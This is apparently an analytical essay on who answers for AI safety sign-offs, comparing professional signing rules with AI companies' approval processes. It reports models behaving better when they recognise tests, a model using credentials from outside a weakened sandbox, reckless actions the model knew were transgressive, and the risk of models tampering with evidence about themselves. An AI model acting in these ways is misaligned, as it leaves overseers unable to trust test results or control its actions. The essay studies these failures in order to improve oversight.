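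Responsibility can be understood in four senses. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. Legal responsibility includes liability to pay compensation or face punishment. Moral responsibility can be treated as answerability, partly because engineers report problems more readily when they don't fear automatic blame.

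Engineers begin with a diagram of who is supposed to do what. They then use standard prompts such as "late" or "insufficient" to add possible failures, and work out what causal, moral or legal responsibility each role would bear for each failure. Ryan and colleagues hold that an AI system can only be causally responsible, because it has no agency and cannot answer for anything.

The method was designed for systems with a specific purpose, such as cars and medical tools. Its designers explicitly left out general-purpose language models and had not yet tried the method on a real safety case. With those reservations, an analysis of the bank's loss might look like this.

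| Actor | Role | What went wrong | Responsibility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Build and test the pipeline | Insufficient testing on unfamiliar features | Causal and moral |
| Explainer* | Label each feature | Incorrect label, "polite refusal" | Causal |
| Simulator and scoring script* | Score each label | Misleadingly high score for that label | Causal |
| Interpretability agent* | List features related to deception and write the report | Incomplete list | Causal |
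| Test designers | Choose the test situations | Nothing, since the tests did activate the feature | None for this failure |
| Monitoring script and filter* | Check the listed features | Nothing, since the feature was not on the list | None for this failure |
| Interpretability researchers | Review the report | No check of features outside the list | Causal and moral |
| Safety team | Turn the report into a safety claim | Claim too broad for the evidence | Causal and moral |
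| Officer | Decide whether to sign | Insufficient questioning of the claim | Moral for the statement, and causal if the release or the sale depended on it |
| Company | Assign the work and decide on release | Insufficient oversight of the whole process | Causal and moral |

Legal responsibility could fall on any of the people or on the company, but not on the programs. Who bears it depends on the country and on whether its law requires fault. Where the law requires fault, Ryan and colleagues think someone who can show they followed good practice has a strong argument against liability. That argument would not help under strict liability, which does not depend on fault.

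The wrong label was the first visible error, but the explainer that produced it can't be held accountable. The engineers who tested the explainer only on familiar features and the researchers who looked only at the agent's list are the people closest to the error who can be. They must answer for their choices, but they aren't necessarily at fault. The engineers have a good answer if they can show that no collection of unfamiliar features with known meanings existed to test on, and if they told the safety team about the limitation.

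Responsibility for the researchers' omission is harder to assign, because nobody may have told them to check the other 998,000 features. Ryan and colleagues found a similar gap in responsibility in a planned tool that predicts complications of diabetes. In the records used to train it, about 15% of the data was missing for patients from deprived areas, compared with about 5% for others. Clinics had kept the records to treat patients, so nobody was responsible for collecting good data to train an AI system. It was also unreasonable to blame any one clinician, because a single missed entry made almost no difference. The solution was to give the developer the explicit task of compensating for the bias. The AI company could likewise have given a named researcher the task of sampling features outside the agent's list. It could have seen the need for this before the release, because the first diagram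 would have shown nobody doing it.

In the last row of the table, "Company" may stand for hundreds of people. The method can expose this weakness but can't fix it. When Ryan and colleagues diagrammed the Tempe accident, they had to attribute Uber's safety culture and risk assessment to the institution because the accident report named no individuals, and they acknowledged this as a case of many hands. The safety driver, however, had her own place in the diagram. If the AI company's diagram has one box for the officer and another for everyone else with authority over the release, the officer will be the easiest person for customers to blame.

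## How do other professions sign for work they did not do?

Like officers at AI companies, people in other professions sign for work that others did. Engineers put their seals on drawings that assistants prepared, auditors rely on valuations by people outside accounting, and pathologists answer for slides that somebody else examined. These professions have written rules on what the signatory has to check. British military aviation had such rules too, but a fatal accident in 2006 showed that a signature can mean little when nobody follows them.

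### Engineers and responsible charge

In the United States, a licensed engineer signs and seals the plans for structures such as bridges. Assistants may draw most of the plans, but the engineer must have been in "responsible charge" of the work to seal them. The National Society of Professional Engineers quotes a model law that defines this as direct control and personal supervision. The society expects the engineer to take an active part from conception to completion, which seems to rule out someone who first sees the drawings when they are finished.

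States word the engineer's duty differently. The Alabama Administrative Code requires the engineer to have made the decisions on technical policy and design and used professional judgment on every engineering matter in the plans. The California Code of Regulations requires whoever signs to be capable of answering questions from other licensed engineers, which is close to what Lackey wanted from a medical specialist. Section 404.1 of the same code also lets the engineer approve other people's decisions, as long as the approval comes before anyone carries them out. A New Mexico provision, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a licensed engineer to have "critically examined and evaluated" the work.

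Engineers can delegate drafting and calculation, and in California many of the decisions too, but they must still know the work. North Carolina's licensing board recently removed the word "employee" from its rule but still requires the engineer to have "full professional knowledge" of the work and control over it (NCBELS, *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article*, 2024). A rule like that could in principle cover plans drawn by a program, since it concerns what the engineer knew and controlled.

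An engineer who signs a sealed document in Alabama certifies competence in the subject and responsibility for the work product, according to a survey of state rules by the law firm Baker Donelson. State boards also discipline engineers for sealing work they neither supervised nor separately evaluated in writing, which the training provider PDHonline lists as a common violation. The violation occurs when the engineer applies the seal, even if the work turns out to be sound.

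By this standard, the officer in the hypothetical case could not have signed, because the officer had no part in the work before the agent's report arrived. An interpretability researcher who designed the search would come closer to meeting it. Under a rule like California's, that researcher could have approved the agent's list of 2,000 features before the release tests began. Reading the labels at ten seconds each would have taken about five and a half hours. But the feature labelled "polite refusal" wasn't on the list, so the researcher would not have caught it by approving the list.

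### Auditors and their specialists

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly. Some figures depend on knowledge auditors don't have. O'Reilly's *AU-C 620 Using the Work of an Auditor's Specialist*, a guide to one American standard, gives the example of a petroleum engineer who estimates oil and gas reserves.

An auditor doesn't have to be able to repeat a specialist's estimate. For audits of American public companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1210* sets the rules for using outside specialists hired by the audit firm. The partner in charge of the audit, with any supervising colleagues, must look into the specialist's qualifications, experience and reputation, and must not use the work of someone who lacks the necessary skill. They must also check whether the specialist has ties to the company, such as shares, a job or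 a relative there.

Before the work starts, the auditor and the specialist have to agree and document who will test the data, who will evaluate the important assumptions and who will choose the methods. Afterwards, the auditor reads the specialist's report and compares its conclusions with the other evidence. If they conflict, if the methods were unsuitable, or if the report contains a disclaimer that affects its use, someone ordinarily has to do more work. The review should go deeper when more of the auditor's conclusion depends on the specialist, the risk of error is higher or the specialist is less skilled.

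PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) distinguishes specialists who work for the audited company from those the audit firm employs and those it hires from outside. An interpretability agent that a developer builds and runs on its own model would be closest to a company specialist, if it counted as a specialist at all. *AS 1210* defines a specialist as "a person (or firm)", and an agent has no licence, career or professional standing for an auditor to examine.

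Under the international standard ISA 620, the auditor has sole responsibility for the opinion, even when using a specialist's work. Accounting Today's *PCAOB warns audit firms about using specialists* quotes the board's staff warning that an audit may fail to detect a serious misstatement if the firm doesn't properly oversee or evaluate a specialist's work. The board can fine firms and bar individuals from auditing public companies.

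Auditors also have standard ways to report that they could not check everything. An unqualified opinion means that the accounts are fair in all material respects. A qualified opinion means that they are fair except for a stated problem, for example that the auditor could not count the stock in one warehouse. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion, because the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole. (If the auditor has the evidence and it shows that the accounts are badly wrong, the opinion is adverse.)

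The officer's statement that the model shows no sign of hidden aims reads like an unqualified opinion. The officer could qualify a narrower statement about the pipeline's accuracy by saying that its labels are reliable except on the 40% of features unlike those in the test. A claim about hidden aims is harder to qualify this way, because evidence of one could lie anywhere in that 40%, and a single hidden aim would make the claim false. By the auditors' convention, the officer should have disclaimed an opinion on whether the model has hidden aims.

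Accountants use wording like "no sign of" in a review, which is a lighter engagement than an audit. They state that they are not aware of anything in the accounts that needs correcting. Readers of a review report are supposed to know that the accountant did less work. The officer's readers have no established convention for reading such wording that way.

### Cervical screening and the missed finding

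The most dangerous error in a release decision is to miss something, and cervical screening has rules designed for that kind of error. A cytotechnologist examines cervical cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or precancerous changes. Most slides are normal, and a cytotechnologist who overlooks abnormal cells reports the same result as one who correctly finds none.

Under the US federal rules in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and examining 100 must take at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Laboratories may not treat the maximum as a target. A supervisor sets a limit for each person, based partly on how often second readers disagree with them, and reassesses it at least every six months. Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026) gives New York's limit as 80 gynecologic slides, or six minutes each.

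A technical supervisor, usually a pathologist, must confirm every gynecologic slide that the cytotechnologist thought abnormal and sign the report. The laboratory must have a qualified person re-examine at least 10% of negative cases before it reports those results. It chooses these cases at random and must include some from patients with a higher than average chance of developing cervical cancer. The supervisor can therefore leave most negative results entirely to the cytotechnologist.

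Suppose a laboratory reads 1,000 slides as negative, but 20 of them are abnormal. A random 10% sample will contain two of the 20 on average, so even a perfect second reader would leave about 18 patients with the wrong result. But the sample has roughly an 88% chance of containing at least one of the 20. Rescreening is therefore much better at revealing that a laboratory has a problem than at protecting any particular patient.

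When a patient turns out to have cancer or a high-grade abnormality, the rules also require the laboratory to review any negative slides it still has from the previous five years. If it finds a significant error that affects the patient's current care, it must notify the physician and issue an amended report. Each year it also counts how many negative results it reclassified on a second reading, and it compares every reader's record with the laboratory's overall figures. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a sanctioned laboratory could lose its permission to do gynecologic cytology, along with its Medicare and Medicaid payments for that work.

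For the AI company, the negatives are the 998,000 features that the agent left off its list, and ten percent of them is 99,800. One person reading labels at ten seconds each would need about 277 hours, which a large company could easily pay for. At the maximum speed for slides, that person would need 998 working days. The slower pace is probably more realistic, because someone has to look at the passages that activated each feature. A reader who sees only the words "polite refusal" will pass the feature a second time.

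Even then the second reader would be worse off than a cytologist, who has learned from many confirmed cases what cancerous cells look like. Nobody has a comparable collection of hidden aims. Companies could still copy the five-year review by storing enough of each test run to search it again whenever someone discovers a new kind of concealed behaviour.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when fuel overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a hot duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

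Military regulations had required a safety case for aircraft like the Nimrod since 2002. BAE Systems, the aerospace company, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the Nimrod Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

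According to the Nimrod Review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". It had neither closed nor classified Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct. At the handover meetings, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team signed too, without reading the reports carefully, and later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

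Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Nimrod sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

The Review faulted QinetiQ, the independent adviser, for failing to read the reports, check how BAE had judged the risks and ask sensible questions at the meetings. QinetiQ could have done all of this without redesigning the aircraft. The ministry was entitled to delegate the analysis, but in the Review's words the project team also "outsourced its thinking". The team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case without adequate supervision.

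Blame extended beyond the people who signed. The Independent reported that the Review named ten individuals: five from the ministry, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. Two of the ten were senior military officers who had presided over years of cuts and reorganisation. The report on the Uber crash in Tempe, by contrast, did not name the company's managers.

Haddon-Cave had broader complaints about military safety cases. He said auditors tended to examine the process and ignore the substance. Consultants who might never have visited the aircraft wrote long documents with little input from the people who flew and maintained it. He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". He recommended the name "Risk Case" for the same reason.

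An AI company can make all these mistakes, including assuming that a new model is safe because the previous ones caused no disaster. It might do worse in one respect, because the agent's report to the officer includes no count of the features that nobody has tested or understood. BAE Systems had a list of hazards with a status for each, so a reader could have counted the open ones.

### What changes when the delegate is a program?

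In all four practices, the people doing the delegated work were answerable for it. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) argues that software agents lack much of what makes delegation to people workable, and gives four reasons. The paper is about computer security, where agents already write patches and change firewall rules.

One difference between a human colleague and an agent is that people are responsible by default. A colleague who approves a change can face questions, testify and lose a licence. When an agent approves something, nobody is responsible unless the organisation has arranged for someone to be. A company can address this by naming a responsible person for each of the agent's tasks, but the arrangement will mean little if that person gets only a summary and a button marked "approve". Dykstra, like Lawton and colleagues, calls such a person a liability sink.

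Agents also work faster than people can review, so they can overwhelm meetings, audits and signatures, which suit the amount of work that humans produce. The cytology rules address a similar problem by limiting how many slides a person may examine in a day, which leaves the laboratory to hire more readers or accept fewer slides. An AI company could likewise cap how many of an agent's findings one reviewer may approve in a day. The cap would slow releases, and a company under competitive pressure might not keep to it voluntarily.

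Dykstra's third reason is that outsiders can steer an agent through anything it reads, such as a document with hidden instructions. People can be manipulated too, but organisations recognise the usual methods and train staff to resist them. An interpretability agent reads text written by the model it is examining, so that model could steer it. The checks in *AS 1210* are for financial and family ties, so they would not reveal this.

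Finally, people tend to signal the limits of their understanding by hesitating or admitting that they don't know. Dykstra argues that current AI systems write almost as fluently without good grounds as with them, and that their stated confidence is only weakly related to their reliability. The reports written by Yoo's model, for example, rarely included a warning that the evidence was weak.

This last difference weakens the analogy most, because the older rules depend on delegates expressing doubt. A disclaimer in a specialist's report ordinarily requires the auditor to do more work. A cytotechnologist can report a slide as unsatisfactory, or its cells as "of undetermined significance", and the second result sends the slide to the supervisor. An agent that never expresses doubt will never trigger such a check. Developers may be able to fix this, for example by requiring the explainer to mark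 features it can't interpret and then testing whether it marks the right ones. Dykstra's claim is about current systems, and better ones may report their uncertainty more accurately.

The Nimrod case shows that delegating to people can be unsafe, and Dykstra doesn't claim otherwise. The staff of BAE Systems and QinetiQ were professionals whom an inquiry could question and name. They worked slowly enough for anyone to keep up, and the safety case contained doubts marked "Open" and "Unclassified", but the signatories ignored them. The means of holding people to account existed throughout but were used only after the aircraft was lost.

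### Don't professionals already rely on machines?

One objection to Dykstra's first reason is that doctors rely every day on blood analysers, which aren't answerable for anything either. Auditors likewise run software over a company's entire list of transactions, where they once checked a sample by hand. If nobody minds that these tools can't testify or lose a licence, it seems unfair to hold that against an interpretability pipeline.

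A tool doesn't have to be answerable, as the reply says, but laboratories have to establish how well an instrument works before they report patients' results. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, a laboratory that introduces an unmodified test system with federal clearance must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and the range of values the system can report. A laboratory that builds its own system has to establish these figures itself, along with the smallest amount the test can detect and which other substances interfere with it.

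After that, each day the laboratory runs a test with a yes-or-no result, it must include a sample that should come out positive and one that should come out negative, and handle both the same way as patients' samples. If these controls fail, it can't report the results and has to re-evaluate every patient result since the last acceptable run. At least every six months, and whenever it replaces a critical part that may affect performance, it verifies the calibration at the bottom, middle and top of the range.

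Most of this would apply to a pipeline. The range it could report on would be the kinds of feature on which researchers had measured its accuracy, which would exclude the other 40%. Harmless passages about deception would count as an interfering substance. A new version of the explainer model would count as a critical part, and the company would have to repeat the checks before using it.

For a positive control, the company would run a model with a hidden aim planted by researchers through the same pipeline as the new model. The best success rate in *AuditBench* was 58%. Taking that as a rough guide, the search would miss the planted aim in a single control 42% of the time, and the chance of passing five independent controls would be under 7%. No medical laboratory could report patients' results from a test that failed its controls this often. *AuditBench* also offers no negative control,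 because every model in it had a hidden behaviour.

Planted aims may not resemble those that arise in ordinary training, which would make them poor controls. This objection is fair and may have no good answer at present. Medical laboratories sometimes lack control material too, and the rules still require them to find another way to detect errors and monitor the test over time.

Audit software does a simpler job than either. Much of it applies a rule the auditor chose, such as finding every payment above a certain amount, and a person can repeat the calculation on a few entries. When the PCAOB updated its rules on technology-assisted analysis in 2024, it focused on the reliability of the electronic data and on what auditors do with the items the software flags. The software's output is evidence that the auditor still has to interpret.

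Cytology laboratories may use machines to help read slides, provided they follow the manufacturer's instructions and still meet the other applicable requirements. But people define in advance the kind of abnormality the machine looks for, and somebody else decides which patients to test. Parts of an interpretability pipeline, such as the sparse autoencoder and the monitoring script, also carry out fixed operations, and a company could validate them much as a laboratory validates an analyser.

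The interpretability agent also decides which features matter and what the results mean. In the other professions, a specialist or the signatory does this. Controls can measure how often the agent's conclusions are right on known cases, but they don't give it the independence that auditors look for in a specialist. Dykstra accepts that AI systems will help produce evidence, but treats certifying that the evidence is good enough as a separate task. If one agent selects the features, interprets the results and declares the search adequate, the company is relying on that agent's judgment alone. A second model with the same prompts, tools and data would add little, so Dykstra recommends checks that the agent did not write and can't alter. In the hypothetical case, a person outside the agent's workflow could choose the control models and keep their identities secret until the report was finished.

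## Who signs at AI companies now, and on what evidence?

The officer in the hypothetical case signs a statement about a model. AI companies' published rules are mostly about approvals. They specify who may approve a model for sale, but not whether that person vouches for any particular claim about it.

### Two approvers at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes how the company approves its risk assessments. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, staff with the relevant expertise assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and the criticism, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company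 may develop or release. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors.

The two officers' approval isn't enough if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, and a major reason for going ahead is that rival developers would create much of that risk anyway. The board and the Trust then have to approve the report themselves. This rule makes sense because the argument about rivals is easy to abuse. But under it, the directors have less say over a finding of low risk, which is the finding that a company under commercial pressure would most like to reach.

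Under the policy, a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves decisions about models, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and receives reports that someone has broken it. As checks on this concentration of power, staff can also report to an executive who is not under the officer, and at least one board member must receive any report about the officer's conduct.

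Outsiders can therefore identify the two officeholders who accepted a risk. But approving a report is a weaker commitment than sealing an engineer's plans in California, because Anthropic's policy does not require the two approvers to examine any of the underlying evidence or be able to answer other experts' questions. At least 200 employees do receive the full, unredacted report, and some of them will know where the evidence is weak.

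The approvers also have more to judge now. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy set capability levels and the safeguards that each required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Under that version, approvers could check whether the company had met a condition, whereas now they mostly have to decide whether an argument is good enough.

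In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Mowshowitz complained that the company went ahead with Claude Opus 4.6 on the basis of a survey of its own employees.

In October 2024, Anthropic publicly disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged that these procedural lapses posed minimal risk. The disclosure was about the company as a whole and named no individuals.

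### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the Safety Advisory Group as an internal group of leaders from across the company. When OpenAI updated the framework in 2025, it explained that this group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. "OpenAI Leadership" makes the decision and can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a release until the company resolves any safety concerns.

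The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are the easiest people to identify, because OpenAI named them when it announced that the committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. But the committee hears about safety evaluations from company leaders, whose decisions it is supposed to oversee. Customers also can't tell from the term "OpenAI Leadership" whether one executive or several approved the model.

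OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this unusual duty when OpenAI restructured. It should protect directors from pressure to put shareholders first, but it doesn't give them better evidence for their decisions.

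In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new legal requirements. The document has sections on deciding whether to accept a risk and on allocating responsibility for managing it. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

That August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. The other groups may do the work just as well, but a customer who later questions one of the old team's judgments will find no team to answer for it. If a named person had signed the judgment, people could still ask them why, even if they had since changed jobs.

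OpenAI's September 2026 post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* is about training rather than release. The Preparedness Framework already requires safeguards during development if a model reaches its "Critical" capability threshold. Approving a training run is harder than approving a release, because nobody can examine the internals of a model that doesn't exist yet. The approver would have to reason from earlier models, or have researchers pause the run at intervals to examine the partly trained model.

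Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's equivalent, the Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels needs a safety case before general release. As at OpenAI, the approver is a group, in this case a corporate governance body that has to find the safety case adequate.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic investigated this problem using a method called steering.

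Researchers first collect activations from passages in which the model treats its situation as a test, and from similar passages in which it doesn't. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, v. The model then takes the safety tests again while software changes its activations h:

h′ = h − αv

The constant α sets how strongly the software suppresses whatever v represents. Researchers also need to subtract a random vector of the same length for comparison, because any large change to a model's activations can make it behave strangely.

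Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests normally, in 3% when researchers suppress the random direction, and in 9% when they suppress v (these numbers are invented). The difference between 3% and 9% suggests that the model's good behaviour depended partly on what v represents. If the rate with v suppressed had also been 3%, the model might behave well whether or not it suspects a test, or it might have recognised the tests through a part of the network that the researchers did not suppress.

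With Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour increased in some tests, which is evidence that the ordinary test results made the model look somewhat better than it was. The increase doesn't measure the true rate, because customers use the model without altered activations. Šekrst and Geld's objection also applies, since v might represent artificial-looking prompts rather than a belief about being tested. That objection matters less to an approver than to a philosopher, because if the model behaves worse when prompts look less artificial, customers will get the worse behaviour whatever the model believes.

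When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in earlier models. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning but released the model in April 2026. The interpretability result did not settle the decision, so someone had to judge whether the concern was serious enough to prevent release.

The same problem affects a more recent release. In November 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program. The model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its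 more restricted version, Fable 5.2, said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did.

The drop from 21% to 3.1% could mean that the model is safer, that it is better at noticing tests, or both. Suppose it recognised a share s of the scenarios as tests and never broke out in those. Its rate in the others would then be

3.1% / (1 − s)

If it recognised half of them, the rate in the rest would be 6.2%. If it recognised 85%, the rate would be about 21%, the same as the overall figure for Mythos 5.1. These figures aren't estimates, since the shares are invented and a model may suspect a test without saying so. But they show how much the interpretation of 3.1% depends on the share of tests the model recognised, which can't be determined from its behaviour alone.

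Anthropic acknowledged that the suspicion makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. It still assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Help Net Security lists interpretability research among the evidence for this assessment, alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Researchers could use steering to suppress the suspicion and see whether the rate climbs back towards 21%.

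### How a finding reaches the word "low"

An interpretability finding can also make a model look worse. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Without that finding, a reader might have supposed that the model didn't know it was overstepping and only needed clearer instructions.

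In the same passage, Anthropic ranked the model's alignment as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of every other earlier Claude model. That ranking came from behavioural tests. The internal finding explains some of the bad behaviour, but a reader can't tell from the passage whether it raised or lowered the model's ranking. The finding also shares a weakness that Zhong and colleagues found in feature labels, since a model may represent an action as forbidden without using that representation in its decision.

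A company often moves from such findings to an overall judgment by comparing the new model with an earlier one. In July, Anthropic supported its judgment of Claude Opus 5 by noting that the model showed no new concerning alignment properties and was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing "very low alignment risk". In May, Anthropic had similarly concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond its most capable model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the latest card's alignment risk under the heading "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta", meaning an account of what has changed since the last assessment.

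Comparing a new model with the previous one saves work, and a small upgrade probably doesn't need an entirely new argument. But undetected increases in risk can add up. Suppose the tests can't detect an increase of less than 10%. If five successive releases each add just under 10%, every one will pass its comparison, but the last model will be about 60% riskier than the one before the series began. Anthropic's policy limits this drift by requiring a Risk Report that assesses absolute risk every three to six months. How well that works depends on whether the people writing each report reconsider the evidence or start from the previous conclusion.

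The baseline for a comparison can also change. On 1 September, less than six weeks after the July Opus 5 card, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after the cybersecurity disclosures, although customers who had relied on that card still had the same model.

In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic stated that it still considered the overall catastrophic risk from misalignment low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report", which it had published before releasing the model. The alignment assessment supports only one of that report's four sub-claims about hidden misalignment, and interpretability is only one of several methods used in such an assessment.

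So a mislabelled feature is unlikely to change the conclusion of "low" on its own, which protects that conclusion from unreliable tools. But a correct warning from the same tools would have to pass through the same stages, and at each one somebody could decide that the other evidence outweighs it.

### What the models did and what people checked

Claude models did much of the work behind the Opus 4.6 card. Mowshowitz described the model as "built with and mostly evaluated by Claude". According to the card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, a model graded the 1,000 transcripts in one check for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst whom Mowshowitz also quotes, objected to Opus 4.6 itself or other Claude models doing so much of the evaluation. He also pointed out that Anthropic, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that ran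 its own evaluations.

Debugging can matter more than grading, because a faulty grade affects one transcript, while a change to the software can affect every result. But people can check a repair more easily than a judgment, since engineers can read the altered code and run it on a model whose faults they already know.

Human involvement doesn't guarantee a better result either. Before Anthropic let its own staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, a team from alignment, interpretability and security had 24 hours to test it, and ran about 12 kinds of assessment in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. But according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card, they missed the most concerning behaviours, which Anthropic found only later, by monitoring employees' use of the model. Anthropic disclosed the failure and planned to improve the process. Approvers can use the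 disclosure to compare one clean result with what the company learned afterwards, and such records are rare in this field.

Companies can also describe their own checks incorrectly. On 10 April 2026, three days after publishing its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected the section on monitoring to clarify that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not all of it. An approver who had read only the first version could have believed that the whole system had withstood an attack.

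Anthropic had Mythos Preview review the alignment report for Claude Opus 4.7. The model commented that the company had produced the evaluation under time pressure and that some questions remained unanswered. These criticisms were useful, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. But the reviewer was another Claude model, and it could not block the report's release.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated behavioural audit across thousands of simulated scenarios as the company's most comprehensive alignment test. Opus 5.5 got the best score of any model so far. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but acknowledged that the testing still had limits.

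METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, signed off on one part of the Opus 5.5 card. It drafted a summary of its findings, Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. But METR assessed whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research, and stated that it did not attempt to assess the model's alignment. A reader who knows only that METR signed off on its part could easily assume that it had vouched for much more.

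Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to cover topics such as the threats it considers, the evidence for each model, the safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the risks. It does not require the company to disclose which findings a language model produced or summarised, how many of them a person checked, or who that person was. The company may volunteer these details, as it did when it described how people reviewed clusters of Mythos Preview transcripts.

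### Can a company use its own models to assess its own models?

Companies have good reasons to try automating review. Nobody could read all the records of a large training run, let alone the activations, and a model that reads everything will probably find more than people who read almost nothing. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats, unusual training data, and concerning behaviour by employees or by the systems themselves.

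Speed is a weaker reason, because companies choose their own deadlines. Anthropic, for example, recently tested Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for longer and with new evaluation methods, according to Dianne Penn, who leads research product management there. She told reporters that "pacing is not like pausing," as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

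Later that month, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced a 14-day wait before the company may use its latest AI to develop a more powerful version, so that researchers can study it first. He also announced a six-week delay. *Anthropic senarelägger släpp*, from the Swedish news site Omni, describes this delay as a wait before public release, while *Anthropic*, from HuffPost Greece, reports that it postpones pre-training, the first stage of building the next model, from November to January.

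In fourteen days, a team of 25 could read all million labels in the hypothetical case, working eight hours a day at ten seconds a label. They would need extra time only to check the passages behind a sample of the labels. The company would have to assign people to the task, though, or the agent would simply have two more weeks to work.

The main criticism of self-assessment is that models from one family may share blind spots. A more serious worry is that a model with hidden aims could tamper with the evidence. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems in wide use inside AI companies may get the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained and "the evidence used to assess their safety". For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence and careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

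That recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it on its own. It also applies only from a threshold that the company says it has not reached. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic judged the model "far from substituting" for its researchers and engineers. But a model can affect the evidence about itself without replacing a research team. Opus 4.6 had the opportunity in February, well before the threshold, when it debugged its own evaluations. There is no sign that it did anything wrong.

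*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) claims that models can repair alignment failures as well as look for them. If one model finds a failure, a second corrects it and a third confirms the correction, every record the approver sees will come from a model. The approver could still ask for a test that none of the three models helped design.

Defenders of self-assessment can fairly argue that human evaluators have interests too, so employees shouldn't be trusted merely because they are human. Mythos 5.2 came out shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, when a bad result would have been expensive, and a language model owns no shares. But investigators can look up an employee's shares, and they don't yet have a similar way to check a model's aims.

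## What do laws and outside auditors require?

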